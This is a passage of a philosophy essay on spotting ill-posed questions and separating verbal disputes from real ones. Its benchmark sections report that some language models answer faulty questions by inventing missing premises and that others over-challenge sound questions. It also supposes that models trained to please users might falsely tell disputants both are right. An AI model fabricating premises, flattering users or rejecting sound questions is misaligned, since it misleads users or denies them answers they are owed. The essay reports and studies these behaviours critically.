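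A question can be hard without having any of these defects. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever discover the chemical composition of the stars. He understood the question but had no method for answering it. In 1859 the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff identified sodium in the Sun from dark lines in its spectrum. Conceptual questions lack an agreed method by definition, so it is easy to mistake a hard one for an ill-posed one.

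### Presupposition and a diagnostic sequence

The logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel gave the notion of presupposition an exact sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* sets out. A direct answer is one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question", whether truly or falsely. A question presupposes a statement exactly when the question can have a true direct answer only if the statement is true. So if A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are the direct answers to a question Q, then

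Q presupposes S exactly when every one of A₁, A₂, A₃, … entails S.

Every direct answer to "On what day did Smith learn that Jones would get the job?", such as "On Monday", entails that Jones would get the job. If Jones didn't get it, every direct answer is false. A reply that denies a presupposition is called a corrective answer, and most theorists don't count it as a direct one. *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands*, a university course page, describes the relation between a question and its direct answers as inheritance, in which the question takes on whatever its possible direct answers presuppose.

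A question can have a true direct answer on one reading and none on another. If Jones lives in France, "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain or in Germany?" has the true direct answer "no" when read as a yes-or-no question. It can also be read as asking which of the three countries he lives in. That reading presupposes that he lives in one of them, so the question then has no true direct answer. Anyone checking a question for faults must therefore first settle which reading is meant.

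These distinctions suggest a sequence of checks for a person or a machine:

1. Write out two or three direct answers. If the question has several readings, do this for each.
2. For every important word, describe something it applies to and something it doesn't. If that is impossible, ask for a definition.
3. Check that the subject is the sort of thing that could have the property in question.
4. List what all the direct answers entail, and check whatever isn't obviously true.
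5. Vary things that the question leaves out, such as the observer's motion. If the answer changes, ask for the missing item or answer for each value.
6. Suppose that all the other relevant facts are known. If the question still seems open, consider whether the concept is indeterminate.
7. If no check has found a fault, treat the question as hard, and say what evidence or argument would bear on it.

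Whenever a check finds a fault, the reply should name it and offer the question that the speaker probably meant.

Most of these checks could become routine, but the sixth can't. Take the question whether Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. It passes the first five checks. Some people still find it open after they've been told Smith's evidence and the contents of both pockets, which may mean that "knows" is indeterminate here. But the woman in Williamson's example, who counted 17 tiles along each side of a square floor, may also find it open whether there are 289 tiles, only because she hasn't finished thinking. To conclude that a question is indeterminate, one has to argue that more thinking wouldn't help.

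### Carnap's attempt at a general test

Carnap hoped for a test that would find pseudo-problems without a separate argument about each. In an essay of 1932 he distinguished two sources of them: words without meaning, such as "teavy", and meaningful words put together in a way that logic forbids. He took his best-known specimen from Martin Heidegger, who had asked about "the Nothing" and answered that it "nothings". In ordinary grammar "Nothing is outside" looks like "Rain is outside", as if both sentences named something. In logical notation the first becomes

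¬∃x (x is outside),

which means that there isn't any x that is outside. No name for "nothing" occurs in it, so there is no subject about which to ask the next question. This is a good piece of diagnosis, because it locates the fault in a particular step that a reader can check. Heidegger's defenders reply that he was using the word to describe an experience, and if so he owed his readers an explanation of the new use.

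To judge whether words have meaning, Carnap relied on the verification criterion. Under its usual form, a sentence makes a meaningful claim only if either its meaning alone makes it true or false, as with "all bachelors are unmarried," or some possible observation would count for or against it. Critics soon applied the criterion to itself. Its meaning alone doesn't seem to make it true, since people who understand the word "meaningful" can deny it without contradicting themselves, and no observation seems to bear on it, so it would be meaningless by its own standard.

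Carnap could reply that the criterion is a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful", like his other explications, and that proposals are useful or useless rather than true or false. This avoids the contradiction but seriously weakens the criterion, because a metaphysician can decline a proposal, and nothing will have shown that her questions are confused.

The criterion also proved hard to state. If it requires conclusive verification, it excludes "all copper conducts electricity", since nobody can test all copper. In 1936 A. J. Ayer tried a weaker version, under which a statement passes if, combined with other premises, it entails an observation that those premises don't entail alone. But "The Absolute is lazy" and the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white" together entail "This is white", which the premise alone does not. So the sentence about the Absolute passes, and any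 other sentence can pass in the same way. Isaiah Berlin was among those who noticed this, and the logician Alonzo Church found a similar flaw in Ayer's revised version.

In 1950 Carnap distinguished internal questions, which are asked within a framework, from external questions, which are about the framework as a whole. People who talk about numbers have adopted a framework, a set of rules for using number words, and those rules show how to answer internal questions. "Is there a prime number greater than 100?" is an internal question, and the answer is yes, because 101 is prime. Someone who asks whether there are *really* any numbers, and isn't satisfied with the trivial reply that 101 is one, is asking an external question. Carnap thought that such a question has no factual content and can only mean "Shall we talk this way?", which people should decide by convenience.

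The American logician Willard Van Orman Quine made two objections to Carnap's view. First, the triviality of "there are numbers" depends on notation. If a language has one kind of variable for numbers and another for physical things, its rules guarantee that there are numbers. If it has a single kind of variable for everything, "there are numbers" becomes a claim about what everything includes, much like "there are rabbits". A choice of notation shouldn't decide whether a question has content. Second, and more generally, Carnap needed a sharp line between truths that language guarantees and truths about the world, and Quine saw no way to draw one. When physicists accept electrons, they adopt a way of talking and a theory at the same time, and judge both by how well the whole system works.

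If Quine is right, "Are there numbers?" is a real question, and we answer it by asking whether our best overall theory needs them. This would disappoint a metaphysician who hoped to answer it by reflection alone. It also means that a program can't detect pseudo-problems from the form of a question alone. Carnap's criterion is still useful as a prompt, because asking what would count for or against an answer is often the quickest way to discover that nobody knows what the question means. But failing to find an observation that would settle a question doesn't show that the question is empty, since philosophers made progress on whether Smith has knowledge in Gettier's example without one.

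### Wittgenstein and the five o'clock sun

Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work offers no test for such questions, but the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) treats philosophical problems as confusions that arise when people take a word away from the activities in which they use it. For example, "It's five o'clock on the sun" has no meaning, because the time of day depends on how high the sun stands in the local sky. Someone might still think they understand the sentence, because they know what "It's five o'clock here" means and assume that it can be the same time on the sun.

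Wittgenstein wanted philosophers to remove such confusions by describing how people use the words, without proposing theories. His example also shows why this is difficult. He used it against the idea that we understand "he is in pain" simply by supposing that he has the same thing we have when we are in pain. Many philosophers see nothing wrong with that supposition. The comparison with the sun can't persuade them unless someone shows that the two cases are alike, and doing so looks a lot like defending a theory of meaning.

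It is also unclear how to recognize success. Wittgenstein compared the treatment of philosophical questions to therapy, and a natural sign that therapy has worked is that the patient stops worrying. But people also stop worrying about a question when they get bored or when someone confidently tells them it is silly. A language model trained to make users feel that a question had gone away would be rewarded in all these cases.

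### Explaining why a question seems meaningful

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, proposed a stricter standard in essays from 2008. He suggested asking which mental process makes people feel that there is a question about free will, instead of asking whether they have it. The feeling exists even if free will doesn't, so the new question has an answer.

His illustration is a factory where workers sort blue eggs containing the metal vanadium, which they call "bleggs", from red cubes containing palladium, which they call "rubes". A simple neural network for this job could have one unit each for colour, shape, texture and metal, all connected to a central unit for "blegg or rube". If it were given a purple egg containing palladium, the central unit might remain halfway between the two values even after the network had registered every feature. A creature with such a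 brain would feel that it was still missing one fact, whether the egg is *really* a blegg. A network that connected the features directly to each other could do the sorting without a central unit, so it would have no such unit left unsettled. People may likewise feel that a fact is missing when they consider Parfit's question about Greta Garbo's cells.

Yudkowsky adds that the dissolution isn't complete if any feeling of an unanswered question lingers. This test helps guard against stopping too early, but it is too strict, because a misleading impression can persist after the question it prompted has been dissolved. For example, the moon looks larger near the horizon than overhead. Asking why it swells falsely presupposes that it does, as a photograph will prove, yet it still looks larger to people who know this.

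David Chalmers raised the parallel issue for consciousness in 2018. The hard problem, as he had named it in the 1990s, is why the physical processes in a brain are accompanied by experience at all. The *meta-problem* is why people think and say that there is a hard problem. The utterance "I can't see how neurons could produce the taste of coffee" is a piece of behaviour, so it should have an explanation in terms of brain processes. Illusionists, who hold that consciousness of the puzzling kind is an illusion, expect that explanation to finish the matter. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

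There is a complete explanation of people's beliefs about consciousness that doesn't mention consciousness. If so, it would be a coincidence if those beliefs were true, so nobody is justified in holding them.

Explaining a belief doesn't always undermine it. A neuroscientist could in principle explain how the woman's brain got from "17 tiles along each side" to "289 tiles" without mentioning any floor. How many tiles there are would still be a real question, because her brain multiplied correctly and anybody can count the tiles. It seems that explaining why a question seems real removes the question only if the explanation would work equally well with nothing for the question to be about, and there is no other reason to think the question is real.

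Both conditions hold for the purple egg, but at most partly for free will. Yudkowsky suggests that people choose by imagining several actions as available and comparing them, so each action feels possible even if physics settles the outcome. That may well explain the feeling of openness, but it doesn't answer whether people deserve blame for what they were always going to do. People also have reasons to ask that question that come from law and everyday life.

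For consciousness, the main dispute is over the second condition. Chalmers accepts that the meta-problem probably has a physical solution but denies that this would dispose of the hard problem, because he thinks the taste of coffee needs explaining as well as what people say about it. An illusionist will answer that there is no taste in the puzzling sense, only Chalmers's judgment that there is one. They could agree on every detail of the explanation and still disagree about whether it leaves anything out.

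### A question that a physicist dismissed too early

Albert Einstein spent much of his later life asking whether particles have definite properties when nobody measures them. In 1954 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli wrote to Max Born that it was no use racking one's brain about whether something exists if one can't know anything about it. He compared Einstein's questions to the old one about how many angels can sit on the point of a needle.

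Ten years later the physicist John Bell showed that a version of the question had testable consequences. In a later form of his argument, two particles fly apart to two laboratories. Each laboratory makes one of two measurements, and every result is +1 or −1. Suppose that each particle carries its results with it, a₁ and a₂ for the first and b₁ and b₂ for the second, and that neither laboratory's choice affects the other's result. Then

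a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ − a₂b₂ = a₁(b₁ + b₂) + a₂(b₁ − b₂).

If b₁ and b₂ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. The total is therefore always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs can't exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and since the 1970s experimenters have repeatedly measured values above 2. So the particles can't carry their results with them in the way assumed above.

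Bell didn't settle everything Einstein had asked. David Bohm's theory gives particles definite positions at all times, lets distant events influence each other, and agrees with the experiments. But Pauli had been wrong to think the question idle. He could think of no observation that would bear on it and concluded that none existed, which is close to applying the verification criterion.

The two errors also differ in how easily people discover them. A critic who reads an answer to a nonsensical question may notice that it makes no sense. When someone dismisses a real question, the inquiry usually ends there. A trusted adviser could do a lot of harm this way, and a machine that talks to millions of people could do even more.

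### Answering nonsense

When a question has no answer as posed, language models err mostly by answering it anyway. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected more than 15,000 faulty science questions from about 100 students and tried 1,000 of them on four models, all now old. One question concerns packs of cards that contain 543 clubs. Jake has taken 561 clubs and returns 111, and the student asks how many are in the pack now. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 and answered 93. When asked whether the question was faulty, it responded that Jake had more clubs than the packs contained. The table shows the percentage of faulty questions that each of three models recognized as faulty.

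| Instruction to the model | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 34.9 | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Answer it, but mention any problem | 48.6 | 24.5 | 40.1 |
| Say whether the question has a fault | 88.1 | 90.8 | 95.0 |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to act on it. The last row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because all 1,000 questions were faulty and a model that called every question faulty would have scored 100%.

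Training on problems with checkable answers may make models worse at recognizing unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing context or answers that nobody knows. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined to give a definite answer 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They also declined less often in mathematics, where the extra training had improved their accuracy. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing information. Larger models did hardly better than small ones.

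Other studies from 2025 had similar findings. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a problem lacked a necessary premise. They often noticed the gap early, then repeatedly guessed at what the user had meant. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that such models internally register whether a problem can be solved but don't say when it can't. A likely reason is that every problem in training had an answer, so models were never rewarded for objecting to one.

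The people who check models' answers can also reward the wrong response. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined a test for models that score other models' answers. One prompt, "Why can brown rice not speak correct English?", was a clear category mistake in Ryle's sense. The answer key ranked a reply that made up a hip-hop slang expression above one that called the question nonsensical. The test's makers wanted to penalize needless refusals of harmless questions, but they also penalized a correct objection.

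Newer models vary widely in how often they reject nonsensical questions. Arena, a company that compares AI models, describes a 2026 test called BullshitBench v2, in which Peter Gostev gave more than 80 models 100 nonsensical questions written in professional language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, Qwen 3.5 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48% each, DeepSeek V3.2 13%, and the older GPT-4o-mini 2%. More reasoning often lowered the score. The ability seems to depend largely on training, since some developers' models do much better than others of similar size.

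Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the test, objects that it measures how a model replies as well as what it has noticed. One question concerned the "fiduciary intensity" of paragraphs in a company resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash remarked that this isn't a standard legal term, then proposed a definition and built a scoring scheme on it. All three language-model judges gave the answer zero. About 6% of the failing answers contained an explicit remark of this kind. Carnap might have sympathized with the model, since an undefined term needs a definition. But a lawyer who skimmed the reply could easily conclude that lawyers measure fiduciary intensity, so the low mark is defensible. The objection helps explain the result about reasoning, because most models wrote longer answers when they reasoned more, and the extra length tended to make such remarks easier to miss.

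### Objecting to sound questions

All 100 questions in BullshitBench v2 are nonsense, so a model could get a perfect score by rejecting every question. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested for this kind of overcorrection in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, using both faulty and sound questions to compare methods that make a model look for false presuppositions. The methods that caught more false presuppositions generally also rejected more true ones. Without outside sources, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false presuppositions in a set of questions about cancer but accepted only 33% of the true ones. On simpler factual questions, when it could search the web, it rejected 94% of the false presuppositions and accepted 76% of the true ones.

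Those last figures are a problem in practice because most questions are sound. Wang and colleagues judged that about 13 in a sample of 100 real questions to chatbots had a false presupposition. If each question has one presupposition that matters, a model with the better pair of figures would, in 1,000 questions, rightly challenge about 122 of the 130 faulty ones and wrongly challenge about 206 of the 870 sound ones. More than six in ten of its objections would be mistaken. When the score weighted the two kinds of question realistically, answering without checking beat every method of checking.

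The cause was poor fact-checking, as the models tended to reject whatever they couldn't confirm. Pauli reasoned the same way. A model can confirm hardly anything in philosophy by looking it up, so this habit would be especially damaging there. Some tests might even encourage it. Kirichenko and colleagues' collection includes moral dilemmas, and a model is supposed to withhold a definite answer to at least some of its moral questions, so a philosopher with a well-argued view about such a dilemma would fail.

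### Faults that nobody planted

A test designer who deletes a premise from a good problem knows what is wrong with the result. Naturally occurring faults are harder to find. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) found this with five small open models, using several signals to try to tell faulty questions from sound ones. The scores below give the probability that a randomly chosen faulty question looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

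| Signal | Benchmark that draws the two kinds from different sources | Real questions from one Reddit forum |
|---|---|---|
| The words in the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| The model's confidence in its own answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| The model's internal states | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

A crude count of words was enough to identify most of the unanswerable questions in the benchmark, so a model could score well there without understanding what was wrong with them. On the Reddit questions, that clue mostly disappeared, and the models answered those with false premises as confidently as the others. Telling a model to check the premises made it wrongly challenge 57% of the sound ones. Using the model's internal states to decide when to challenge tripled the proportion of objections that were justified, so the model had some usable knowledge, though far less than the benchmark had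 suggested.

Stronger models also struggle with accidental faults. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, paid mathematicians and students to write new problems and rejected some because they contained a contradiction, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. They kept 99 of these as a test, which a model passes by diagnosing the fault. The best model, GLM-5, did so in 49% of its attempts, GPT-5 in 43% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 27%. GLM-5 diagnosed 74% of the problems at least once in three tries, so it often missed faults it could find. Longer reasoning and larger models brought steady gains on the difficult sound problems but not on the faulty ones. These models' successors may do better, but the comparison suggests that skill at diagnosing faults doesn't simply come with mathematical ability.

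*XYBench* (2026) concerns mistaken assumptions about how to approach a problem, which fact-checking won't reveal. Someone who asks a model to repair the definition of knowledge as justified true belief may be making such an assumption. The request contains no false claim, and a model can always comply by adding another condition, but a good colleague might ask whether the person needs a definition.

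The hardest faults to find in philosophy are those that everybody shares. A planted fault is one that someone has already recognized, and the usual objection to it is probably in a model's training text. Before relativity, almost everyone who wrote about time assumed that distant events either happen at the same time or don't. A developer could train a model only on text from before 1898, when Henri Poincaré questioned that assumption in print, and ask it whether the lights on Earth and the Moon flashed at the same time. It would be impressive if the model asked how anyone would compare the two times. A direct answer would prove much less, because nearly every physicist of the period would have given one too.

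## Telling verbal disputes from real ones

In *What Pragmatism Means*, a lecture published in 1907, the American philosopher William James describes an argument among his companions on a camping trip. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk, and a man on the far side runs round the tree to see it. However fast he runs, the squirrel keeps the trunk between them, so he never sees it. The man certainly goes round the tree, and the companions were arguing about whether he also goes round the squirrel.

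James told them that the answer depended on what they meant by "going round". If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man goes round. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel faces him through the trunk the whole time. Each party had asked a well-posed question with a correct answer in the sense they intended, and the trouble arose only when the two parties talked to each other.

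### Barring the word

A first attempt at a definition would be that a dispute is verbal when one person asserts one thing and the other denies a different thing. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, finds this too narrow. Suppose both campers mean by "go round" whatever English speakers in general mean by it, and one of them is wrong about what that is. Then one asserts exactly what the other denies, yet the argument is as pointless as before. His own definition is roughly this:

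A dispute over a sentence is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means.

A dispute can be verbal even if the parties can't define the expression behind it. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that a whale is a fish while listing its lungs and warm blood. He and a zoologist could agree about all of its anatomy, though neither could say exactly what "fish" means. Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on the particular people having it, so the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between some people and a real one between others. "The man went round a squirrel" can start a real dispute if one camper thinks the animal was a mouse. Many disputes are partly verbal and partly real, and people can also agree verbally, by accepting the same sentence in different senses.

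It is often hard to find out what people mean, so Chalmers suggests a method that doesn't require it:

1. Bar the disputed word and its close synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, and whose settlement would lead them, if they are reasonable, to settle the original question.
3. If there is one, argue about that sentence instead. If it contains another suspect word, bar that word too and repeat.
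4. If there isn't one, the original dispute was probably verbal.

If two people disagree about whether a man is a murderer, they can stop using the word and still disagree about whether he stabbed anyone. But people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else in the sky. They may still disagree about how astronomers should use "planet", but Chalmers doesn't count this as a remaining dispute about Pluto, since it concerns Pluto only through the word "planet".

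For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers replaces the word with two new ones. For example, freedom₁ could be the ability to do what one wants, and freedom₂ the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. If the parties disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, they have a real dispute and now know what it is. If they instead agree that freedom₁ is enough for a modest kind of responsibility and that only freedom₂ would justify punishing people because they deserve to suffer, they were probably arguing about a word. Chalmers suggests that Peter Strawson and his son Galen may have had the real dispute, and that J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom, two other philosophers who took opposite sides on free will, may have had the verbal one. If so, whether a dispute about free will is verbal depends on who is having it.

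### Running out of words

Two people disagree about whether a surgeon who kills one visitor to save five patients acts rightly. If they can't use the word "right", they can still disagree about whether she *ought* to do it. But if they also can't use "ought", "permissible" or any other moral word, they can't state a disagreement. They agree that five people will live and that the visitor didn't consent. Judged by step 4, their dispute looks verbal.

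Chalmers thinks this conclusion would be hasty, because the two sides may just lack more basic words for their disagreement. He calls a concept bedrock if nobody can clarify real disputes about it in more basic terms. His candidates include the moral "ought", consciousness, existence and possibly explanation. If two people disagree about whether mice are conscious, replacing the word with "have experiences" hardly helps. "Car" is not bedrock, because people who agree about an object's wheels, engine and use but disagree about whether it is a car are arguing about the word.

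The exception is necessary, but a stubborn arguer who can't say what a dispute is about can escape by declaring the disputed word to be bedrock. Chalmers admits that he has no foolproof test. If a concept keeps turning up in analyses of other concepts and resists analysis itself, that is some evidence that it is bedrock, but perhaps nobody has found the right analysis yet. Philosophers also disagree about particular cases. Daniel Dennett, for example, would deny that consciousness is bedrock. So the method reduces many disputes to disputes about bedrock concepts, or about which concepts are bedrock, and these are as hard as any in philosophy.

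### Charitable translation

Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, uses a different test. He knows a woman who insists that a drinking glass is a kind of cup, and he imagines a whole community that talks as she does. A visiting linguist could interpret the community's word "cup" as covering glasses too. This would be more charitable and more plausible than supposing that these people mean what we mean by "cup" and keep making baffling mistakes about objects in front of their eyes. The woman's sentence is then true in that community's language, Hirsch's denial of it is true in his, and the only question left is which of the two languages is English.

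In general, Hirsch counts a dispute as verbal if each side ought to agree that a community that talked like the other side would be speaking truly in that community's language. But charitable interpretation has limits. Suppose someone says there are 146 coins on a table that holds 18 rows of seven, or 126. A linguist could try to invent a language in which the claim is true, but the speaker would take it back if she counted, so a community of such speakers would be bad at arithmetic. The test therefore applies only once evidence and argument have stopped changing anyone's mind.

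Hirsch also invents a philosopher called Shmgettier, who says that Gettier's Smith does know, because his belief is true and justified. No argument will change Shmgettier's mind. Hirsch considers the dispute with him verbal. Shmgettier's community uses "knows" for justified true belief, while we use it for something narrower that we can't quite define. Chalmers' method seems to give the same result, since both sides can agree about Smith's evidence, his luck, and whether he had a right to be sure. But not every dispute about Smith is verbal. A student who first says that Smith knows, and changes her mind when someone points out whose coins make his belief true, had a real disagreement with Gettier. And some philosophers take knowledge to be bedrock, in which case barring the word "knows" wouldn't show that the dispute is verbal.

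### Whether there are tables

Hirsch's main target is the debate over when things make up a further object, which many outsiders find absurd. All sides agree that there are particles arranged in the shape of a table. According to common sense, there is also a table. Mereological nihilists deny that anything has parts, so they accept the particles but deny that there is a table. Universalists hold that any collection of things makes up a further object, so they accept the table and also an object made of the table and the person sitting at it.

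Sud and Manley, in *Quantifier Variance*, imagine three tribes, each of which talks as if one of these views were plainly true. On Hirsch's approach, the nihilists can interpret the common-sense tribe's "there is a table" as true whenever there are particles arranged tablewise. The common-sense tribe can interpret the nihilists' "there is" as covering only things without parts. Each side can thus make the other's statements come out true. Hirsch concludes that the debate is verbal, and that since the participants claim to be speaking plain English, common sense wins. (This doesn't make furniture depend on language. If everyone adopted the nihilists' way of talking, the sentence "There are no tables" would become true, but nobody's dinner would fall on the floor.)

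He doesn't think every metaphysical dispute fails in this way. People who deny that numbers or sets exist seem unable to interpret all of their opponents' statements in a way that makes them true. Someone who identifies pain with a brain state also can't find an interpretation that makes a dualist right.

Sider (2009), in *Ontological Realism*, defends the debate about tables. He begins by showing that the word "table" isn't responsible for it, because the parties agree about what a thing would have to be like to be a table. Take a world that contains exactly two particles. The universalist accepts, and the nihilist rejects, the sentence

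∃x∃y∃z (x ≠ y & x ≠ z & y ≠ z),

which means that there are at least three things. (With n particles, the universalist counts 2ⁿ − 1 things and the nihilist counts n.) The sentence doesn't mention tables, so if the dispute is verbal, the parties must mean different things by "there is".

Sider also points out that both parties would reject Hirsch's translations. When two people argue about whether geese live by "the bank", one will accept "river bank" and the other "financial bank", and the argument ends. But the universalist won't accept that "there is a table" only means that some particles are arranged in a certain way. Sider calls such translations "hostile". He concedes that this doesn't refute Hirsch's side, which can reply that the philosophers are wrong about what they are asking.

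His main reply is that true descriptions can differ in how well they match the world's structure. Before some chosen future date, a thing is "grue" if it is green; from that date on, it is "grue" if it is blue. A community that described colours with "grue" and similar words could avoid saying anything false, but it would still describe the world badly, because its words would group things that don't belong together. Sider thinks one meaning of "there is" likewise fits the world's structure better than the others. All three tribes might then speak truly, yet one would have the best language, and philosophers could reasonably try to find out which.

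Sud and Manley separate two claims that this reply makes it easy to confuse: that each tribe's "there is" has a meaning that makes its statements true, and that none of these meanings is better than the rest. Hirsch needs both to show that nothing deep is at stake, and Sider can grant the first while denying the second, which leaves a real gap in the argument from charitable translation. But Sider's examples are much more persuasive for words like "green" and "electron" than for "there is". Physicists who grouped electrons with dinner jackets would find no useful laws, but physicists can predict everything particles will do without deciding whether those particles make up a table. So the debate over tables may be real even though nobody has a good way of settling it.

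### When the word is worth arguing about

Philosophical disputes that people call merely verbal should often continue, although, according to Cohnitz (2020) in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, people who call them that seem to imply that they should end. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, describe two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have just tasted the chili they are making for a party. Oscar says that it is spicy, and Callie says that it isn't. They may agree completely about how it tastes and differ only about how hot a chili must be to count as spicy. Each uses the word to recommend a standard for it, which Plunkett and Sundell call a metalinguistic negotiation. The cooks mean different things by "spicy", and what each literally says may be true, but they still disagree about how to use the word at this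 party, which matters if they are writing labels for the guests.

*Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2023) distinguishes metalinguistic negotiations, which are about how a word should be used, from disputes about what a word already means, which a dictionary or a survey might settle. One of its examples is whether waterboarding is torture. Two officials could agree about everything that happens to the prisoner and still disagree about whether to call it torture. A great deal may depend on the answer, because laws forbid torture and people react to the word. Chalmers agrees, and he treats the dispute over Pluto as partly a question about what "planet" ought to mean. Such questions belong to the redesign of concepts that Carnap began.

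Treating every moral dispute this way would be a mistake. In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques argues that negotiating over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real dispute about values. The officials' dispute shows why one might think so. An official who objects to waterboarding wants it to stop, and she would hardly be satisfied if her colleague agreed to call it torture but carried on with it.

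### Does a language model understand what it says?

Suppose Ana and Ben watch a language model explain why Ines, the beekeeper with the mixed-up transmitters, knows that one of her hives has gained weight once she has weighed it by hand. Ana says the model understands the story, and Ben says it doesn't understand a word. To find out whether they disagree, we ask each of them to say what the other is getting wrong without using "understand", "comprehend", "grasp" or "know what it means". Their answers might produce this list.

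| Question without the barred words | Kind |
|---|---|
| Does the model's verdict change when a relevant fact changes, and stay the same when only the wording does? | Empirical |
| Does it keep track internally of which reading came from which hive, and does its answer depend on that? | Empirical |
| Does it use what it can state, for instance by objecting to a faulty question without a prompt to look for faults? | Empirical |
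| Should a beekeeper act on its advice without checking it? | Evaluative, though its error rate is relevant |
| Does it deserve credit for a good explanation? | Evaluative |
| When it writes "hive", does it refer to hives? | Still disputed |
| Is there any experience involved when it processes the story? | Still disputed, and perhaps bedrock |

Some of these questions still contain suspect words, such as "refer", which we can split into two senses. A speaker refers₁ to hives if its use of the word derives, through other people's use, from actual hives. It refers₂ to hives if it has also perceived some of the things it talks about. Ana and Ben can probably agree that a model trained only on text refers₁ and doesn't refer₂. Ben may add that reliable advice requires reference₂, but they can test that empirical claim by comparing models trained with and without images. If he has nothing to add,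 their dispute over that line of the table was verbal.

The question about experience is harder to split. Ana may hold, as Dennett would, that answering the empirical questions above would also answer this one, while Ben holds that it would remain open. Hirsch's test could mislead them here. Chalmers points out that if some people say that only humans are conscious and others say that flies are too, charity would have us interpret the two groups as using the word in different senses. But if consciousness is bedrock, they may mean the same thing, and one group may be wrong.

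Ana and Ben's next step depends on their answers. If Ana only meant that the model handles changes to the story well, and Ben only meant that it has no experiences, they did not disagree about the model. If they disagree over one of the empirical questions, they can run a test, though they may still interpret the result differently. For example, the older models that Ahn and colleagues studied often answered faulty questions even though they could identify the faults when asked. Ana might count identifying the faults as success, while Ben might count answering the questions as failure. They would then have to say which ability they care about.

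They might also agree on every line and still say "it understands" and "it doesn't". The dispute would then be verbal, but it might still matter. Ben may want to withhold the word because people will trust a machine too much if they hear that it understands them, while Ana may want to use it because people will underestimate the machine if they hear that it is only predicting words. This is a metalinguistic negotiation, and each has a respectable reason. But they would do better to argue about how far to trust the model, since its record of errors is direct evidence on that question.

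### What a machine would have to do

To help Ana and Ben, a machine would need to track how each of them uses the word "understand". Asking for definitions isn't enough, because people often can't give good ones. The machine would also have to ask about cases, such as whether a parrot or a pocket calculator understands anything, and find out what evidence would make each speaker withdraw their claim. If people disagree about how many coins there are and counting them would settle it, the machine doesn't need to look for two meanings.

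It would then have to restate the dispute in words that don't favour either side. "Does the model just shuffle symbols?" avoids the barred word but favours Ben. Finally, the machine should check that both speakers agree that the restatement covers what they meant. Otherwise it may interpret them uncharitably and announce that they agree when both would deny it. Their answers aren't conclusive, because people sometimes accept a summary out of politeness, or reject a fair one because it makes their position look weak. A fluent model is especially likely to make the mistake of telling both parties that they are right in different senses. This is false whenever the dispute is real, but it is pleasant to hear, so a model trained to please its users may say it too often.

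There seems to be no published test in which language models sort verbal disputes from real ones. The nearest is *Illusion of Alignment* (2026), which tests whether models can detect disagreements that the people in a conversation haven't noticed. Some of these were planted in the test's dialogues, and 116 came from real meetings, whose participants confirmed them. *Illusion of Alignment* sorts the disagreements into six types, including one where people use the same term with different meanings and another where they share a goal but would judge its achievement by different standards. It also checks whether a program could do well just by finding ambiguous phrases and asking about them. The test is a useful measure of how well models track what each speaker means, but it concerns the reverse of James's problem, since his companions were openly quarrelling and hadn't noticed that they agreed.

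*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) examines another part of the task. Contracts and technical manuals often give a familiar word, such as "pool" or "position", a special meaning, and a model that sees only a few passages may miss the definition. The paper tests GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek Flash with multiple-choice questions, including 1,244 that state a new meaning outright to check that the models can follow a definition when they have one. People rarely state their definitions in an argument, so the condition without a definition is closer to what Ana and Ben would need. But it still involves only one usage in one document, while a verbal dispute involves two usages of the same word.

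A direct test could use pairs of conversations about the same sentence. In one, the campers agree about every movement by the man and the squirrel but still argue about whether he went round it. In the other, they both use "go round" to mean passing its front, sides and back, but they disagree about whether the squirrel stayed still. A model that offered James's distinction in both conversations would get the second one wrong, because those campers need to find out what the squirrel did.

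## Whether ideal reasoners would reach the same answers

Once James separated two senses of "going round", his companions could expect to agree, since they had all seen the same man and squirrel. Many philosophers hope that real disputes would also end if everyone knew enough and reasoned well enough.

Convergence is agreement reached by reasoners who start from different views and reason well. Anyone who predicts it has four blanks to fill in:

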